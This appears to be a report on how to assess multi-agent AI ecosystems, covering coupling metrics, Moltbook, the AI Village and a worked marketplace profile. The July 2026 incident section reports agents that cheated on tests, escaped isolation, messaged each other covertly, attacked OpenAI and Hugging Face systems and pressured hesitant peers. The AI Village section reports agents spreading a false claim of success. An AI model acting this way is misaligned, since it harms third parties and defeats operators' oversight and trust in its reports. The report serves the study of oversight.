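CAF stands for coupling amplification factor. The baseline is isolated agents that work with text. Liu interprets a CAF above 1 as a sign that agents amplify each other's tendencies, and a CAF below 1 as a sign that their outputs converge.

In a simulation with 30 runs per condition, the ratio was 0.84 for agents that worked with text and 1.40 for agents that worked with images. Agents seemed to influence each other much more strongly when they worked with images. The simulator treated images differently only in one module, which added noise and a shift to each agent's answers. Liu switched this module off, kept everything else the same and measured again.

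| | Module on | Module off |
|---|---|---|
| Images, agents in contact | 1.40 | 0.87 |
| Images, agents isolated | 1.52 | 0.99 |
| Text, agents in contact | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The apparent effect of images disappeared when the module was switched off, so it was an artefact of the module. For any claim of emergent behaviour, Liu recommends that researchers identify the code that could produce the effect by design, switch it off while keeping all other settings and random numbers the same, and measure again. If the effect disappears, they should report it as an artefact; otherwise, it may be a real finding.

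In the middle row of the table, isolated agents scored 1.52, more than the agents in contact, even though isolated agents can't influence each other. A high ratio therefore doesn't prove influence. Agents that work with images should be compared with isolated agents that also work with images. By that comparison, contact lowered the score by about 8% (1.40/1.52 = 0.92), so the apparent strong amplification was actually a slight convergence.

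The same problem affects Liu's main result with a real model. GPT-4o-mini agents scored 1.02 with text and 1.72 with images, which Liu takes as support for the simulation's original prediction. But Liu gives no figure for isolated GPT-4o-mini agents that saw images, so the images may have changed each agent's answers without any effect from contact. Contact in this experiment meant that a program regularly moved each agent's answer probabilities 30% of the way towards the group average. This can't by itself raise the average score, so the images are the more likely cause of the increase.

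The ratio also depends on the number of categories. For one image condition in the simulation, it was 0.88 with three categories, 1.42 with ten and 2.87 with twenty, so the number of categories can determine whether the result counts as convergence or amplification. A second version of the measure compares agents directly with each other, but the paper reports its value for the same condition inconsistently, as 1.53 in one place and 1.15 in another.

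Liu acknowledges many of the weaknesses. Liu attributes an earlier ratio of 3.30, based on only five repetitions, to noise, because the ratio was close to 1 in later runs with at least 15 repetitions and identical instructions for all agents. Liu also lists three of the four main versions of the measure as unverified and proposes a test that the measure has not yet passed. In this test, researchers would increase communication between agents step by step from zero and check whether the ratio changes with it. Each step would need its own isolated control group with the same inputs, or the test could repeat the mistake with the images.

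## Assessing ecosystems already in use

An assessor cannot run a working marketplace a hundred times or cut off all contact between its agents to create a control group. Only one copy exists, and the information about it is split among several companies. Public sources don't fully answer any of the basic questions an outsider would ask.

| What the assessor needs to know | What is public | Who holds the rest |
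|---|---|---|
| Which agents are present, and who owns them | Voluntary registries and public accounts | Platforms, or only the owner if the agent runs on a private computer |
| Whose models they run on | Some companies' announcements | Agents' owners and model suppliers |
| Who deals with whom | Posts and replies on open sites | Platforms, payment companies and each agent's owner |
| What fails | Incidents that reach the news | The companies where the failures happened |
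| Who can intervene | Terms of service and the law | Companies, in private contracts and internal permissions |

Some of this information exists but stays private. When someone buys through Mastercard's Agent Pay, for example, the merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the purchase. Other information may not exist. In a study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues interviewed companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connect their agents. Agents still interact through shared documents, calendars and code, so a list of planned connections would miss many of these interactions.

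Failures are also hard to count. The main public databases mostly record harm that has already become public, and companies worried about their reputation have little reason to report the small, unexpected failures that assessors could learn most from. The safety documents that developers publish with new models don't provide this information either. In August 2026, Anderson found hardly any tests of groups of agents in them.

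### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, is easier to study because its posts are public. *Interaction Theater* (Shekkizhar and Earle, 2026) examines how much the agents responded to each other, using three combined datasets with 800,730 posts and about 3.5 million comments by 22,651 agents over three weeks.

For about 50,000 comments, the researchers compared the words in each comment with those in the post above it and in ten random posts, leaving out common words such as "the". By this measure, 65% of the comments were no more closely linked to their own post than to the random ones. The measure misses comments that discuss the same subject in different words, so the researchers also compared meanings. Of the 56% of comments that shared no words with their post, 29% were still related to it. That leaves about 40% of all comments with neither shared words nor a clear link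 in meaning.

Only 5% of comments replied to another comment. These replies were more relevant, with just 27% sharing no words with the comment they answered. The agents could respond to each other but seldom did, perhaps because the site gave them no shared task. Later comments also added little. On average, about 32% of the words in the fifteenth comment under a post were new, compared with about 10% in the thirtieth, although some decline is normal in long discussions.

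Yet about two thirds of the active agents wrote clearly different comments in different places. An assessor who measured only the variety of the text would have mistaken Moltbook for a lively exchange of views.

Shekkizhar and Earle also had a language model sort 2,000 comments, and it classed 28% as spam and 13% as substantive. Comments unrelated to their post made up three quarters of this sample, a larger share than on the site as a whole, so the site-wide figures are probably slightly better. The researchers report no comparison with a human forum, where many comments are also off topic. They could not see the agents' models or instructions, so they cannot say whether the empty comments came from weak models, owners who wanted spam or the way the site works.

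The number of accounts is a poor measure of how many people are behind them. According to Reid and colleagues, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million Moltbook agents. If these people own all the agents, they have 88 each on average. Counting replies could underestimate how much agents influence each other, because an agent can read a false claim and act on it without replying.

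### The AI Village

The AI Village gives a closer view of far fewer agents. By the time Christine Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer for Asterisk, 27 agents were working together for eight hours a day. They habitually wrote down lessons and then ignored them, so counting documents would mislead an assessor. A better assessment would measure how often agents open an old lesson when it applies and how often they repeat a recorded mistake.

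The records can also be wrong. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and shortens the file if it is too long. This process tends to keep conclusions but drop the doubts about them. In one project, the agents built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and offered it to charities. Heifer International sent a polite refusal, which was probably automatic. The agents recorded the reply as evidence that the tool was useful, and by the end of the campaign they were telling others that Heifer was using it to check more than 100 million people.

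Anyone who asked the agents about this would have received a confident, consistent and false answer, but a phone call to Heifer would have settled the matter. Logs also need checking. The agents once spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, the agents trusted their logs, which showed only that they had searched for it.

These are an observer's examples from an uncontrolled experiment, so they don't show how often such errors happen. The organisers also set most of the agents' goals, whereas agents in a marketplace work for people with competing interests.

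### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests in which each agent was supposed to work alone. The agents got around the controls that isolated them, exchanged messages without permission, and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to agents' attempts to cheat on the tests. According to Greenblatt (2026), one of three outside investigators, about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

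Copies of one model carried out most of the activity, but they behaved differently. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. Others gave in to pressure, including one that paused because the attack seemed unauthorised, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Many had already found answers that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted, but kept attacking because they wrongly thought the scoring also checked how they had found them.

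The incident shows that agents can organise themselves into a group that their owner neither planned nor noticed in time. An OpenAI team saw signs of the unauthorised messages in late May, but the alert that led to a full investigation came only on 19 July. OpenAI had software that monitors agents' reasoning but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

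One incident does not show how often such attacks happen, and the conditions were unusual. The agents had weaker safeguards than OpenAI's public products. In a later test, OpenAI found that the product's normal instructions and controls could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise its systems. Many of the tasks may also have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks before the incident, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198.

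Drawing conclusions about an ecosystem with many owners is even harder. All these agents had the same owner and similar tasks, so they had good reason to share what they found. Sellers' agents that compete for customers might share less, or only what helps them against buyers. Once OpenAI understood what was happening, it could stop the tests, lock away the model and read all the messages. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 40 companies, no single company could have done this, and any of them could have refused to hand over its logs. Even with only two companies, Hugging Face made the attack public four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents.

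#### What the outside investigators could check

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their six-day inquiry on OpenAI's premises. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they had to examine more than 70,000 messages and files, and 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning. Even if the three had split the reading and each read for eight hours a day, they would have had about seven seconds for each message or file and no time for the transcripts.

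Wijk and colleagues therefore relied heavily on AI, including an agent that had taken part in the attack. They do not think it deceived them, but they cannot be sure. Their inquiry covered events up to 13 July, but OpenAI says the agents kept attacking its internal networks until 19 July. OpenAI could also remove information from the published findings, though Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from cases they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

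This access was unusually good but still left gaps. Outside assessors also need enough time, analysis tools independent of the agents under investigation, and a say in which events they examine.

### Why assessment gets harder when nobody governs the whole

Reid and colleagues distinguish three levels of governance, and a system's level determines how much an assessor can test. That level depends on the least governance that any two interacting agents share.

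| Level | Who governs | What an assessor can test |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation governs every agent | The whole system, in a contained copy |
| Federated | Several organisations accept common rules | The whole system, if every organisation takes part |
| Open | Nobody governs the whole, though some owners adopt voluntary standards | One owner's agents, against stand-ins for the others |

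A system can become part of a larger one without its owner noticing. Suppose a bicycle shop builds an agent to answer customers' questions and tests it with people. If customers start to send their own agents, the shop's agent will be operating in a system that the shop has never tested and doesn't control.

Under federated governance, a company cannot copy its partners' agents into its own test environment. It can test with imitations, but the results then depend on its guesses about how the real agents work. Reid and colleagues suggest that the common rules should require joint tests. They also want each organisation to keep signed records that investigators can combine, since a failure may begin in one company and cause damage in another.

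In an open environment, nobody can force owners to identify their agents, join a test or switch anything off. Agents may also have abilities that their owners want to hide. A single example proves that an agent has an ability, but an agent that never shows the ability in tests may still have it.

Tests also go out of date. A booking agent might do well in a market with a handful of competitors, but six months later it could be competing with dozens of faster ones, perhaps partly in response to its own success. Reid and colleagues recommend updating tests regularly and comparing each agent with its own earlier behaviour. The comparison can show that an agent has changed, but not that its market has become more dangerous.

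To get a risky system approved, an organisation usually lists everything the system will do, and an assessor judges the risks before it goes into use. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose agent. As an alternative, Reid and colleagues consider treating an agent like an apprentice, who gains more freedom as evidence of good work builds up, although an agent cannot answer for its mistakes as an apprentice can. An open ecosystem has a more basic problem because nobody is responsible for applying for approval.

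Some of the dangers at this level remain theoretical. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that no one has yet seen agents take over shared infrastructure on a large scale.

### Proposals for monitoring and thresholds

In 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, held a workshop in Paris with 40 experts on how to govern systems of many agents. The foundation's *New Memo* summarises the resulting memo, which calls for standard identities for agents, registries of models, tests of how agents interact, and a way to report incidents before they spread. The memo also recommends continuous monitoring with automatic containment, because people may react too slowly. Liability, insurance and purchasing rules would give companies a reason to cooperate. The memo's title mentions "thresholds", but the foundation's summary doesn't specify a level of risk at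 which anyone would have to act.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026), a broader research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, recommends research on monitoring groups of agents already in use, so that defenders can detect and stop coordinated misuse, and on infrastructure for tracing agents' actions. Its policy summary calls for practical thresholds for unacceptable risk, but only for biological and chemical weapons. A companion report lists the stability of multi-agent systems among ten principles for managing agents, and says that methods in this area are still less mature than in others.

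A useful threshold for an ecosystem would specify what to measure, the limit, who must act and how quickly. For example, if fewer than 95% of paid-for bicycles arrived within a week, the marketplace might have to stop accepting new sellers until it found the cause. The threshold would also need a rule for uncertain results. If an assessor checks 100 purchases and finds that 93 bicycles arrived on time, the true share could be between about 86% and 97%, so the marketplace may or may not have crossed the limit.

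OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind after the July incident. When its monitoring software raises one of the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule works because OpenAI has authority over everything it needs to pause, and nobody has that authority in an open ecosystem.

### A worked profile

Suppose a consumer authority assesses the bicycle marketplace, where 10,000 agents are active. The operator shares its records of messages, sales and expulsions. Owners keep their agents' instructions private, and the owners of 60% of the agents name their model supplier. The authority might produce the following profile, in which all figures are invented.

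| Property | Measured | Estimated | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resilience | After a courier's tracking system failed, deliveries fell to 70% of normal and recovered in three days | Forged reviews could cut honest sellers' sales by 10% to 35% | What would happen if the largest model supplier failed |
| Pluralism | All 100 agents in a test accepted the same 4 of 50 forged listings | The effective number of model suppliers is between 1.9 and 7.1 | Whether the agents serve different interests |
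| Responsiveness | Users got 90 of 200 planted overcharges corrected within a week | 50% to 70% of affected people can reach someone able to fix a problem | What residents without agents would want changed |
| Resistance to domination | The operator's terms let it expel any seller, with no appeal | One owner controls 8% to 25% of sales | Whether sellers' agents would punish a price cut |

Even the measured entries have limits. The recovery figures cover only one shock. The estimate that users got 45% of overcharges corrected has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The operator's terms state that it can expel sellers, but the authority should still check whether a court would stop an unfair expulsion.

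The estimates rest on assumptions, which the authority should publish. Suppose 30% of all agents use supplier A, 20% use B and 10% use C, and the owners of the other 40% don't disclose their supplier. If all of that 40% use A, the shares are 70%, 20% and 10%, the Herfindahl index is 5,400 and the effective number of suppliers is 1.9. If they each use a different tiny supplier, the index is about 1,400 and the effective number is 7.1. The available data cannot narrow this range. The lower estimate of the largest owner's share of sales counts accounts that share a bank account, and the upper estimate adds accounts that merely look related.

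"Unknown" can mean that nobody has looked. To find out whether sellers' agents would punish a price cut, the authority could ask a willing seller to lower its price for a day and watch how the other sellers' agents respond. To learn what residents want, it would need to survey them. But it cannot tell whether agents serve different interests until owners share the instructions they gave their agents or agree to tests of how the agents behave.

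#### Why one score would mislead

The authority might want to turn the profile into a single score to help people compare marketplaces. Suppose it gives this marketplace 0.9 for resilience, 0.7 for pluralism, 0.6 for responsiveness and 0.2 for resistance to domination. The average is 0.6. A marketplace with 0.6 for every property would get the same score, although its sellers would have much less to fear from its operator. The operator of this marketplace could also raise its average by speeding up recovery from courier failures, without giving any seller the right to appeal.

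Missing information makes the problem worse. If the operator kept its rules on expulsion secret and the authority left that property out, the average would rise from 0.6 to 0.73, so the operator would gain from secrecy. If the authority scored every unknown property as zero, it would treat a marketplace that nobody had tested like one that had failed.

Different weights wouldn't solve this, because days of delay and a right to appeal have no common unit. The losses also fall on different people, since it is buyers who wait for late bicycles and sellers who live with the threat of expulsion. A single score can also hide a trade-off, because the gain and the loss can cancel out. Identity checks, for example, create a trade-off between responsiveness and resistance to domination.

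The authority could instead set a separate minimum for each property. It might require that every expulsion have an independent appeal and that 80% of overcharges be corrected within a week, even if the marketplace did well on everything else. It could also require owners to name their model suppliers, which would replace the range of 1.9 to 7.1 with a single figure and show how many agents would stop working if the largest supplier failed.
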